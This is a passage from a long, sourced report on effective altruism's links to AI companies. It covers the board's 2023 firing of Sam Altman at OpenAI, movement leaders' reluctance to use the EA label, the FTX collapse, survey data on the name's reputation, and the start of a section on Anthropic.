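|---|---|---|
| Delaying the choice of a safety expert for the board | Yes | No |
| Saying the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
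| Not disclosing that a GPT-4 test in India had skipped a safety review | Yes | Yes |
| Not telling the board before releasing ChatGPT | Partly | Yes |
| Misreporting McCauley's opinion on whether Toner should leave | No | Yes |
| Saying the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Yes | Yes |

The table helps to explain how WilmerHale could rule out product safety as the cause when the directors talked about it so much. The directors were saying that they couldn't oversee safety if the chief executive gave them false information about it, not that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. However, a lawyer read out the items in the list and McCauley agreed to them, so she might have chosen different ones herself.

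A director didn't need to be an effective altruist to object to such conduct. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a non-profit board cannot accept a chief executive falsely claiming that a model needs no safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, Piedmont Exedra reports, and he assumed that they could prove the facts, but he based his reasoning on non-profit law and OpenAI's stated mission. That mission also explains Toner's remark about destroying the company, which shocked people who thought of OpenAI as a business. The founders had deliberately told the board to put humanity first.

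The votes are harder to reconcile with a coup. Toner and McCauley were two of the six directors, so they needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo for a majority, and neither man seems likely to have just followed their lead.

Sutskever had wanted Altman out long before he approached Toner, whom he had rarely dealt with. In October 2023 she published a paper that he remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. At one point he told Altman that he would support removing her. His memo also criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting an earlier demand by Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, to run all of OpenAI's research. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright. He also opposed the merger. These positions suggest that he wasn't acting on behalf of effective altruists.

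D'Angelo had his own reasons for voting to fire Altman. In 2023 he learned from people at a dinner about possible conflicts of interest in OpenAI's start-up fund, and the board then discovered that Altman owned the fund. In April of that year Altman had tried to remove him from the board, saying that Poe, the chatbot service run by D'Angelo's company, gave him a conflict of interest. Toner thought that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove an active director. Altman could answer that a director who sold access to competitors' models did have a conflict. Either way, the quarrel was about business and control. D'Angelo was also the only director who voted for the firing and kept his seat, which would be strange if the firing had been an effective altruist plot.

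Sutskever started the process, with evidence from Murati, as he and Toner both said in testimony in 2025 and 2026. The directors' explanation has stayed much the same since the day of the firing. Toner described a pattern of problems with honesty and candour, with no single decisive event, and McCauley said that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it.

The trial hasn't settled whether the board was right about Altman. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that he told the jury he was still committed to OpenAI's original mission, but he could believe in the mission and still have misled the board. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on second-hand information and had taken Murati's word for several claims without checking them with the people involved. Murati has since backed up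 one of the most important claims, testifying that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. But she also wanted him back in 2023, because she thought the board's process was untrustworthy and the company was close to falling apart. The verdict doesn't help answer the question, since the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

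The effective altruism movement played a part in the firing, but a smaller one than the coup story claims, and that story is wrong about who acted and why. The firing needed all four votes, including those of Toner and McCauley, the two directors with ties to the movement. Their years around people who worried about AI probably made them readier to treat a skipped safety review as serious. The network may also have helped Toner get onto the board. None of this shows that anyone outside the boardroom directed them.

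### The label after November 2023

Altman had called effective altruism a badly flawed movement even before the board fired him. Afterwards, people including Lehane alleged that the movement had motivated his opponents. The investor Reid Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year, told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the firing might be due to "effective-altruism craziness", but said he was guessing.

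Toner and McCauley said they voted to fire Altman because of his conduct, and neither gave effective altruism as a reason in her published testimony. That omission is weak evidence by itself that the movement didn't influence them, since directors accused of serving a movement have good reason not to mention it. Their account is believable mainly because Sutskever and Murati, who had no such reason, described the same behaviour.

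The firing probably changed what the label meant inside AI companies. The FTX collapse had already linked effective altruism to a donor's fraud. Now Altman's allies were applying the name to directors who they believed would rather wreck OpenAI than let it go on as it was. Anyone who wanted a position of authority at an AI company had a new reason to avoid the label, whatever their views on global health or extinction risk.

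In March 2024 OpenAI also added to its board a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, a former president of Sony Entertainment and the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried that the new members lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

The old ties came up again when OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever in 2025. She asked whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Open Philanthropy was associated with Karnofsky, whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, and whether the Amodeis and Karnofsky were with Anthropic. These connections are real, but Karnofsky joined Anthropic only in 2025, after Toner's vote. The lawyer did not use the term "effective altruism" in this exchange or mention the $30 million that Open Philanthropy had given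 OpenAI.

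## Leaders who did not call themselves effective altruists before 2022

Helen Toner, who voted to fire Sam Altman in 2023, argued in her 2014 essay *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* that people in the movement should avoid calling themselves "effective altruists". Dozens of later forum posts link to the essay. By 2019, a good share of the movement's leaders wouldn't use the label for themselves either, three years before the collapse of FTX gave them an obvious reason to avoid it.

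### A show of hands in 2019

The Centre for Effective Altruism used to hold a private meeting called the Leaders Forum. Jonas Vollmer reported in *Some quick notes on "effective altruism"* (March 2021) that around half of the 2019 participants, "including key figures in EA", had said they did not identify as effective altruists. Vollmer ran EA Funds, which makes grants from donations.

The figure surprised the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who asked for explanations a few days later in *What are your main reservations about identifying as an effective altruist?* (Ngo, 2021). Vollmer replied that people at the session had realised some of them avoided labels in general, so somebody asked who accepted some other "-ism", such as atheism, feminism or utilitarianism, but did not identify as an effective altruist. About half raised their hands, though Vollmer hadn't counted them and said it might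 have been "just 30% or so".

The numbers were small. Staff at the Centre initially listed 58 people to invite, according to the discussion under *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities*. If all 58 had been in the room, half would have been 29 people and 30% about 17. But anyone who refused every label would have kept their hand down, so the number who didn't identify as effective altruists may have been higher than the count of raised hands.

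The Centre chose people who shaped the movement's overall direction, and its staff acknowledged that the event leaned towards longtermism. But Vollmer said that the people who raised their hands were not AI safety researchers or rationalists who had never felt part of effective altruism.

Some organisations were also wary of the name. When a forum user asked which groups had sent people to the meeting, a member of the Centre's staff meant to answer, but one of the groups asked him not to. He explained that some organisations worked mostly with people outside the movement, among whom effective altruism might have a "mixed reputation". The user replied that the reputation was not toxic and that secrecy looked worse. An employee of MIRI, which was happy to be linked to the movement, thought it sensible for some groups to keep their distance in case its reputation worsened. Concern about the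 movement's reputation therefore existed before the scandal, but it was mild enough that people could disagree about whether it justified such precautions.

### "Effective" sounds boastful

In 2011, William MacAskill and his colleagues were looking for a word for a kind of person. In an email that October, reproduced in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, MacAskill asked what to call "someone who pursues a high impact lifestyle". The phrase they chose, "effective altruism", turned out to be awkward for describing a person.

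Toner attributed the difficulty to grammar. A feminist is someone who believes in feminism, but "effective altruism" combines an ordinary adjective with an ordinary noun. People who call themselves effective altruists may therefore mean "I think effective altruism is important", while listeners hear "I am unselfish, and good at it."

Michelle Hutchinson, one of the people at the 2019 forum who didn't identify with the label, said a main reason was that calling herself an effective altruist felt self-aggrandising, though she was comfortable with "feminist" and "utilitarian". She couldn't be sure that she was altruistic rather than doing work she enjoyed, and she found it even harder to know whether she was effective. But she wrote that if someone asked whether she was an effective altruist, the most truthful answer was "clearly 'yes'".

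Aaron Gertler, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and edited the label out of other people's drafts, compared it to calling someone a great pianist. Anyone who plays the piano is a pianist, he said, but he asked who decides whether they are a great one. Vollmer had seen the name annoy outsiders. During a ballot initiative in Zurich, city officials asked him, unprompted, why he considered them ineffective.

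Some people wrote "aspiring effective altruist" to sound more modest, but the phrase is too clumsy to say aloud. Vollmer preferred to play down the brand and tentatively suggested "global priorities" as a new name for the community. Ngo thought that sounded arrogant too. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had considered the same name in 2015 while working for the Centre, and he feared it would attract people who wanted power.

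### Identity, caution and culture

Several of the people who answered Ngo wanted to follow the advice in "Keep Your Identity Small", a 2009 essay by Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham. Graham argued that people stop thinking clearly about a subject once it becomes part of their identity, so they should identify with as few things as possible. David Nash, who had never called himself an effective altruist, thought that staying outside the label made it easier to notice the movement's flaws and to talk to sceptics. Another commenter, MaxRa, felt fully part of the community but preferred to describe facts about his life, saying "my diet is vegan" rather than "I am a vegan".

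Habryka complained that representing the movement had made him anxious and averse to risk. He thought the movement sought prestige and avoided anything that might cause bad publicity. While he identified as an effective altruist, he imagined critics objecting to his ideas before he had worked them out, and people got angry if he did something that might hurt the movement's reputation. He had to distance himself inwardly from the movement for at least two years before he felt able to have new ideas again.

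Gertler asked Habryka what he had done since then that he would not have done before. "Almost everything I am now working on," Habryka answered, including LessWrong and his public explanations of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. The fund belonged to the movement, so Habryka was still helping to decide where its money went after he had given up the identity.

Toner made the more philosophical argument that effective altruism is a question, roughly "How can I do the most good with what I have?", whereas feminism is an answer to the question of whether men and women should be equal. She saw malaria nets and AI safety as only the current best guesses, which should change with the evidence, so nobody needs to believe in a particular cause to belong. She could imagine disagreeing one day with everyone in the movement, but not giving up the question.

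Toner's description of effective altruism as a question fits what many effective altruists hope to be like, but it leaves out a lot about the movement. A commenter pointed out that the question comes with a method, which includes treating everyone's interests as roughly equal and being willing to compare causes. Toner agreed and said she would add this if she rewrote the essay. In 2019 another forum post was titled "Effective Altruism is an Ideology, not (just) a Question". By then the movement was more than a question, since it also had conferences, a major funder and well-known favourite causes.

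Other people disliked parts of the culture. Josh Jacobson was put off by effective altruists who showed little respect for outsiders' achievements. A user called riceissa had made no close friends in the movement and thought most of its members were followers or promoters. He was less reluctant to call himself a "rationalist", which suggests that he wasn't objecting only to labels.

Some people who worried about AI may have avoided the effective altruist label early on because they thought the movement was about other causes. Gordon Worley, for example, once saw it as a movement about poverty and animals. His main concern was existential risk, so he assumed he was an outsider. His reservations disappeared when the movement took up longtermism.

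Ngo had asked for reservations, so the discussion can't show how common any of them were. People may also have given the more flattering version of their motives. A commenter in a later discussion admitted that when he called himself "EA adjacent", he couldn't tell how much he was being strategic and how much he was just tracking his own status. But these explanations were given before there was a scandal to distance oneself from, and several came from people who went on working for the movement, so they are hard to read as excuses for leaving.

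### What the surveys asked

Ordinary members seem to have accepted the label more readily. In the first EA Survey, 813 of the 1,146 people who answered the question "Could you, however loosely, be described as an EA?" said yes (Hurford, Reese and colleagues, *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*). The following year, 2,352 of 2,904 sincere respondents said they would consider themselves effective altruists (.impact, *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*).

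Rethink Priorities has two sets of figures for 2018. *EA Survey 2018* kept valid responses from 2,607 self-identified effective altruists, out of 3,537 people surveyed. *Subscribers and Identifiers* covered only people who knew of effective altruism and broadly subscribed to its ideas. It called those who also accepted being described as effective altruists "identifiers" and the rest "subscribers".

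| Year | Accepted the description | Share | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 of 1,146 | 71% | Everyone who answered the question |
| 2014 | 795 of 966 | 82% | Those who had heard of effective altruism |
| 2015 | 2,352 of 2,904 | 81% | All sincere respondents |
| 2018 | 2,607 of 3,537 | 74% | Everyone surveyed, including unusable responses |
| 2018 | 2,582 of 2,884 | 90% | Those who subscribed to the basic ideas |

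The surveys don't show a clear trend in the label's popularity, and they tend to miss people who dislike it. The figures 71%, 81% and 90% on their own would suggest that it was becoming more popular, but the 2018 share is either 74% or 90% depending on who is in the comparison. That gap is bigger than most of the apparent changes between years.

The wording makes the figures even harder to compare with the Leaders Forum. In 2017 the survey team told people to say yes if they broadly agreed with the core ideas, "even if you don't like applying the term to yourself", according to a comment under McGeoch and Hurford (2017), *EA Survey 2017 Series*. Hutchinson could have answered yes to that and still raised her hand at the Leaders Forum. A survey could therefore correctly find that nine in ten supporters accepted the description even if half of their leaders avoided it.

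The 2018 subscribers also differed from the leaders who refused the label. They were newer to the movement and less involved in it. 5% had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, compared with 33% of those who identified as effective altruists, and 9% ranked AI as the most important cause, compared with 16%. Some newcomers may have felt they hadn't earned the name. In 2015, 37% of those who answered a question about this said that worries about not being "EA enough" sometimes held them back.

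After 2018 the EA Survey team stopped asking about the label. They replaced the question with a scale on which people rate their own engagement (Moss and Sleegers, 2022, *Announcing EA Survey 2022*). The lowest level in *EA Survey 2019 Series* is for someone who has heard of effective altruism but doesn't engage with it at all. The scale is probably a better measure of involvement, but because of the change, the EA Survey has no figures on how many people accepted the label just before FTX collapsed.

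### "EA-aligned" and "EA-adjacent"

Some people who avoided the noun "effective altruist" described those involved as "EA-aligned". The term refers to people, projects or organisations that share the movement's aims and ways of reasoning, and is unrelated to AI alignment. In 2019, the Centre's staff mentioned a Leaders Forum invitee who had run at least three "EA-aligned projects".

The term worked better for projects than for people. One forum user, who found it in 440 posts, noticed that newcomers looked uncomfortable when he asked whether they were "aligned". The question sounded like a test of loyalty, and some thought being aligned required giving away a fixed share of their income or not eating meat. He switched to "participants in EA" for people and "EA-affiliated" for organisations.

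Calling oneself "EA-adjacent" requires less agreement. Effective altruists did not invent this use of "adjacent". In *extremist-adjacent* (Horn, 2021), a discussion on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, a contributor traced "alt-right adjacent" and "SJW adjacent" (for "social justice warrior") to Twitter posts from 2016. Effective altruists also used the word for whole communities. *Communities adjacent to effective altruism*, an entry by Pablo on the forum's wiki, suggests rationalists, forecasters and people who study the causes of progress as examples, and cites a March 2021 post by Ryan Carey.

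By 2022 writers were applying the term "EA-adjacent" to individuals. That June the scientist Michael Nielsen published long notes on why he was not an effective altruist, which he thought might interest "EA-adjacent people" (Nielsen 2022). On 1 November, in the comments on the new EA Survey, a lawyer used "EA-adjacent folk" for people who donated to the movement's charities but had no contact with its community. The term became much more common after FTX filed for bankruptcy ten days later, but it began as an ordinary description of people at the movement's edge.

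The EA Forum's staff later made fun of people who disclaimed the label. As an April Fools' joke, they announced that they were renaming the site the "EA-Adjacent Forum" because, although they worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, they were "not really members of the EA community". They cited deep disagreements with the movement, including over the spelling of "Centre". One reader claimed to be "EA-adjacent-adjacent", and another asked whether that was a bit self-aggrandising and proposed "aspiring EA-adjacent" instead.

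### Is refusing the label an evasion?

In *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, a forum discussion from April 2025, one participant called "I don't do labels" a "bullshit non-response". He argued that some labels describe people well, and that a speaker can always add how far a label applies. He said that nobody asked about their relationship to Nazism would reply that they didn't do labels, and that listeners would be suspicious of anyone who did.

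Another participant replied that effective altruism has no membership policy and includes people who disagree about ethics, animals and how much the future matters. Many people who worked on its causes in Britain had avoided the name before 2020, so some of those now accused of dodging the question might be giving the same answer they would have given then. A third person reversed the Nazi example, arguing that plenty of people who think fascists are horrible would hesitate to call themselves "antifascists" because the word suggests activism or membership of particular groups.

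The replies are persuasive about declining the label. Agreeing with a movement's ideas doesn't oblige anyone to take its name, and a listener may associate the name with the community's habits before its ideas. But the replies don't excuse someone who uses dislike of the name to avoid saying what they have done with the movement. Habryka rejected the identity and still described his work for the movement in the same conversation.

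A general dislike of labels also does not explain well why people raised their hands in 2019, since the question was only for those who accepted other labels. They needed a reason for refusing this one in particular. Hutchinson had such a reason, but she still thought that if someone asked her directly whether she was an effective altruist, the honest answer was yes.

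## The collapse of FTX and what it did to the name

Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's biggest donors, used its ideas to sell cryptocurrency while some of the movement's leaders were avoiding the label. Advertisements for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, showed him and said he wanted to make "the biggest global impact for good". FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later found that he had defrauded its customers.

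### Earning to give

Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he had lunch with William MacAskill. Most accounts date the lunch to 2012, but TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, says they met in 2013. MacAskill persuaded him to take a highly paid job in finance and give the money away, which effective altruists call *earning to give*. A trader who donates $300,000 a year can pay five charity workers $60,000 each, which may do more good than taking one of those jobs.

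Bankman-Fried worked for the trading firm Jane Street. In the autumn of 2017 he started Alameda Research with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to donate half its profits. Naia Bouscal, an engineer there, told TIME that the pitch to recruits was "this is an EA thing". The early money came from effective altruist donors too. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. Bankman-Fried also sat on the Centre's board until 2019, the year he started FTX.

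Bankman-Fried's work, money and friendships tied him to the movement. After FTX collapsed, MacAskill said that Bankman-Fried had not lived up to effective altruist morals. That may be true, but he had been an effective altruist in every way anyone could check.

### What the Future Fund promised and paid

In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation opened the FTX Future Fund, with Nick Beckstead in charge and MacAskill as an unpaid adviser. *Announcing the Future Fund* promised at least $100 million that year for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and said the fund could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Safe AI development was among the fund's main interests.

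The fund gave money away unusually quickly. It held a three-week open call, received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69. It also gave over 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they thought promising. Its staff checked each proposal for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours.

By the summer the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them, but for only $20 million, or 15% of the money. The movement itself got $34 million, and work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes got $30 million. Regrantors chose 60 of the 76 AI projects, so much of this money reached individuals and small groups. One of the larger sums, $490,000, paid for a nine-week summer programme to teach up to 100 students about machine learning and AI safety. (FTX's stake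 in Anthropic was a separate investment.)

TIME reported that the fund had given more than $160 million to effective altruist causes by the time of the collapse. Over $33 million of that went to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Fortune (2022) reported that Beckstead also advised Longview. The people recommending grants and the people receiving them were often colleagues, and many of them now depended on the same donor.

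### The collapse and the demand for the money back

FTX was supposed to keep its customers' deposits safe, but Bankman-Fried had let Alameda use them. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in early November 2022, FTX couldn't pay, and more than $8 billion was missing.

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted in Fortune (2022), they wrote that the fund would be unable to honour "many committed grants". Researchers who had been counting on those grants had to find another funder, and the largest left was Open Philanthropy.

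In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The following March a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Organisations that had already received their grants could also have to return them. The administrators of a bankrupt company try to recover money for the people it owes, and they can sometimes demand it from recipients who did nothing wrong. The British and American charities called Effective Ventures, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, reached settlements with the administrators. *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023) gives the total as $26,786,503, equal to everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

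### What the leaders had heard

Alameda's managers had tried to remove Bankman-Fried in April 2018, a year before FTX existed. Four of them called him to a meeting in Berkeley and offered to buy him out. In a planning document that TIME saw, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers, and wrote that he would lie for his own gain. Bouscal recalled the firm didn't know how much money it had. Bankman-Fried refused to leave, so the managers resigned, along with about half of the 30 employees.

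Around that time, according to TIME's sources, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken sole ownership of Alameda after promising to share it, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. In emails that TIME reviewed, one senior effective altruist wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor". Bouscal, a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay, said that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side", based on what she understood from Mac Aulay's end of a phone call.

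Within about a week of the bankruptcy, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had reported on the dispute.

None of the people who gave these warnings told the leaders about a specific crime or foresaw the fraud, which prosecutors say began in 2019. A former Alameda employee makes a similar point in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. Staff who left before FTX opened could not have known first-hand what it did with customers' deposits.

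This is a good defence against the charge that the leaders knew about the fraud, but a weaker defence of how warmly they kept recommending Bankman-Fried. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him to offer an introduction to Bankman-Fried. "You vouch for him?" Musk asked. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied. If TIME's account is right, at least three people had warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried by then. MacAskill could have decided that the warnings were mistaken, or that the money was worth taking anyway, without personally vouching for him.

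### What the inquiries found

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. They found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including its trustees and the leaders of its projects, had known about the fraud. Halperin, who led the investigation, said this was consistent with testimony at the trial that only Bankman-Fried and three other people had known about it.

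Effective Ventures paid for the inquiry and did not publish the details, saying that publishing them could expose confidences and give up legal privilege. Halperin's public statement ended in a friendly tone for an independent investigator, praising everyone's "genuine commitment and dedication to the EA mission". Still, the trial gives his main finding some outside support.

Mintz's published conclusion is about knowledge of a crime, so it does not resolve the more awkward question raised by the 2018 warnings, which were about Bankman-Fried's character. *EV updates* concedes that criminal knowledge "isn't the only concern".

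Britain's charity regulator, the Charity Commission, looked at how Effective Ventures' trustees had protected the charity's money. Two of them had roles at FTX's foundation or the Future Fund, so they had obligations on both sides. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reports that the commission thought the trustees had acted quickly and diligently once FTX failed. That finding doesn't address whether they should have relied on Bankman-Fried before the collapse.

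### What effective altruists thought afterwards

In December 2022 Rethink Priorities added questions about FTX to its survey of the movement, and 1,312 people answered them. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* found that average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than respondents remembered it being at the start of November. The researchers called the fall significant but small. A reader commenting on *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA* thought it very large for such a scale. That view has some merit, since people rarely give low marks to a community they have chosen to stay in.

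Respondents had lost more confidence in the movement's institutions than in its ideas. The crisis gave 58% of them concerns about its central organisations, 48% concerns about the leaders of those organisations, and 25% concerns about its principles. About 31% had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leadership.

When the scandal was fresh, 38% of respondents said they were now less likely to associate with effective altruism in public. People who gave most priority to longtermist causes, which include AI, said this less often than those who favoured global poverty.

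In a smaller follow-up survey of 398 effective altruists a year later, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" while continuing to promote its projects or ideas. Only 4% had stopped working on effective altruist projects altogether, and under 3% had stopped donating.

Average satisfaction in the follow-up was 6.77, down from 6.99 just after the collapse, but FTX was no longer the main complaint. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 13% called FTX a very important reason, fewer than cited the movement's choice of causes or its leadership in general. In the much larger 2024 survey, average satisfaction had recovered to 7.11, almost the same as in 2022.

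Like the movement's earlier surveys, these tend to miss people who have left, so they probably understate the damage.

### How many Americans know the name

People tend to overestimate what they have heard of, so when Rethink Priorities surveyed the public about effective altruism, it first showed them a list of terms and asked which ones they recognised. In 2024 and 2025 the list included a made-up term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which about 8% of Americans claimed to have heard of.

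People who ticked "effective altruism" then said how well they understood it, and those who claimed at least a basic understanding explained it in their own words. The researchers judged the explanations by two standards. An answer met the *permissive* standard if it alluded to some of the movement's core ideas, and the *stringent* standard if it clearly described one or named someone connected with the movement. They excluded definitions copied from the internet.

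In an earlier version of the survey, in 2022, some people whose explanations of effective altruism met even the stringent standard had probably looked it up first. That version also listed "gastronomic realism", an obscure term that 2.8% of all respondents said they knew, compared with 10.4% of those who met the standard.

| Survey of US adults | People surveyed | Permissive standard | Stringent standard |
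|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| July to September 2024 | 4,890 | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February to April 2025 | about 5,600 | 1–2% | about 1% or less |

The first row comes from the survey behind Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, conducted seven months before the collapse. Awareness of the movement appears to fall in the later surveys, which is hard to believe given that the scandal stayed in the news for more than a year. The researchers were probably stricter, or better at spotting false claims of awareness, in those surveys.

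In both 2024 and 2025, 12% of Americans said they had heard of effective altruism, several times the share who could explain it. More claimed to have heard of Bankman-Fried (20%) and FTX (16%) in 2025. Between 1% and 2% said they had heard of MacAskill, about the same share as for a name the researchers had invented.

### What those who know it think of it

The survey report *Pulse 2024* found that 51% of people who met the stringent standard had a positive opinion of effective altruism and 38% had a negative one. Among everyone who met the permissive standard, including the stringent group, 70% had a positive opinion and 22% a negative one. One reader concluded that people like effective altruism less the more they know about it.

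The researchers replied that an answer met the stringent standard if it proved that the person had come across the movement, even if the rest of the answer was wrong. Someone who wrote only that effective altruism had something to do with Bankman-Fried would pass, while someone with a good but vague understanding might not.

The stringent group had only 39 people, so the 38% with a negative opinion is about 15 people. Nine people in the group mentioned FTX in their explanations, and all nine had a negative opinion. Without them, about 20 of the remaining 30 would be positive and six negative, which is close to the permissive result. There is no good reason to leave the nine out, because FTX is part of what the name means to them. But a percentage that changes this much when nine people are removed can't support a claim about American opinion.

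In 2025, Rethink Priorities found that 65 to 70% of people who knew of effective altruism felt positive about it and 20 to 28% felt negative, depending on how strictly the survey tested their awareness. Those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement lower. Among people who met the stricter test, they gave it an average of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who hadn't heard of FTX. This is consistent with the scandal having hurt the name, although people who follow financial news may also differ from others in other ways.

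People responded better to the ideas than to the name. When the researchers described effective altruism in a few sentences to people who hadn't heard of it, 64% responded positively in 2024 and 57% in 2025, and fewer than one in ten responded negatively. These responses came before US officials began attacking the movement by name in 2026.

### Is the name worth avoiding?

Judging by these numbers, someone speaking to the general public has little reason to avoid the name. Of 100 randomly chosen Americans, one or two would know what effective altruism is, and they would probably like it.

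But people who run AI companies or lobby governments tend to deal with people who are more likely to have heard of effective altruism. Awareness was highest among men, people aged 25 to 45, the well-paid and graduates of top universities. Other work by the same researchers suggested that awareness could average over 10% at elite American universities, and they expected it to be much higher than normal among young people in Silicon Valley. Of 100 job applicants from those universities, about ten might know the name. At the rates found in 2024 and 2025, two to four of those ten would dislike it.

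No one knows whether people in AI companies or in Washington dislike the name more than that. A reader of *Pulse 2024* asked for a survey of people in technology and policy, and the researchers said they would be happy to run one if somebody paid for it. Without such a survey, an executive who thinks the label would lose her a hire or a vote is relying on her own impression. She may well be right, since both the FTX trial and the fight over OpenAI's board were big news in her industry. But the people most likely to react badly to the name are also the most likely to know about her past links to the movement, so a denial may not help her much with them.

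### Silence, separation and new names

The movement's organisations said very little in public for months, which left journalists and critics to explain what had happened. MacAskill and Beckstead both cited the Mintz investigation in declining to answer TIME's questions. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* later admitted that the charity had made mistakes that hurt the community. It explained that the charity's new chief executives had too many urgent duties to say much, and that it was hard to acknowledge people's pain while separating real mistakes from reasonable decisions that had turned out badly. The charity also had obvious legal reasons to be careful, including bankruptcy claims.

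In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that its projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, would become independent organisations. The separation would make a scandal at one less likely to put the others' money at risk.

Some organisations changed their names or the way they described their work. The best-known case is Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving for its own reasons. The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research used to fund doctoral students studying how to do the most good in general. It is now called Forethought and works on how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI.

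Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, argues in the 2026 essay "Effective Altruism Will Be Great Again" that the collapse of FTX sped up two changes already under way. The movement was becoming more professional, and more of its members had decided that AI mattered most. An AI safety group can hire an accountant by offering her a decent salary and saying that AI might be dangerous, without needing her to care about drowning children or give up meat. Reardon writes that this approach was a sensible experiment until FTX turned it into "the only lifeboat in a storm".

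### The call to use the name again

By 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism had decided that keeping quiet was a mistake. In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, it said that the movement had let critics define it, and called for "honest and positive messaging" from people who shared the movement's principles. It treated growth as evidence that the movement was recovering from FTX. By that measure the plan has worked so far, since the Centre aimed for growth of 7.5 to 10% in 2025 and got more than twice that without spending more.

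hbesceli (2026), in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, objects that this treats FTX as a problem with the brand. The writer, who worked at the Centre until March 2026, argues that FTX happened within the movement as well as to it, because its leaders had celebrated Bankman-Fried. Better publicity can fix a misunderstanding, but people who lost trust for good reasons need to see the organisations become more trustworthy. The December 2022 survey supports this view, since its respondents doubted the movement's organisations much more than its principles. Growth is also poor evidence that trust has returned, because newcomers in 2025 had never lost it.

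MacAskill argued in 2025 that effective altruists should feel a kind of "civic duty" to associate with the movement. Dropping the label may protect one person's career, but if everyone with a good reputation drops it, the public will mostly hear it in connection with Bankman-Fried. hbesceli doubts that duty is the answer. Many experienced members call themselves "EA-adjacent" partly to protect their reputations, but also because they no longer recognise their values in the community. hbesceli also thinks the community offers little to people who already have an impactful job.

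Reardon is more optimistic and wants people in the movement, including those at Anthropic, to say openly that they are effective altruists. "It has always looked silly to deny it," he writes, and he sees nothing in the movement worth denying. One reader replied that her values hadn't changed since 2022, but conferences had filled up with people working on AI who could seldom help with her work and sometimes looked down on it. She still wanted to use evidence to do a lot of good, but no longer felt that belonging to the movement helped her do it.

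## Anthropic: founders, investors, trustees and donors

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, probably has more documented ties to effective altruism than any other large AI company. Effective altruists were among its first staff and investors, Holden Karnofsky is married to its president, and its founders have promised to give away most of their shares. When FTX failed, its bankruptcy administrators took over its stake of about 8% in Anthropic. But Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and most of its money came from investors with no known link to the movement. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public in the largest such offering on record.

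### The founders and the people they hired

Seven OpenAI employees, led by siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also said that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had clashed personally. OpenAI's board fired Altman for a similar lack of trust nearly three years after the group left.

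Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Most of its early staff came from AI safety, and Nolan reports that many also came from effective altruism.

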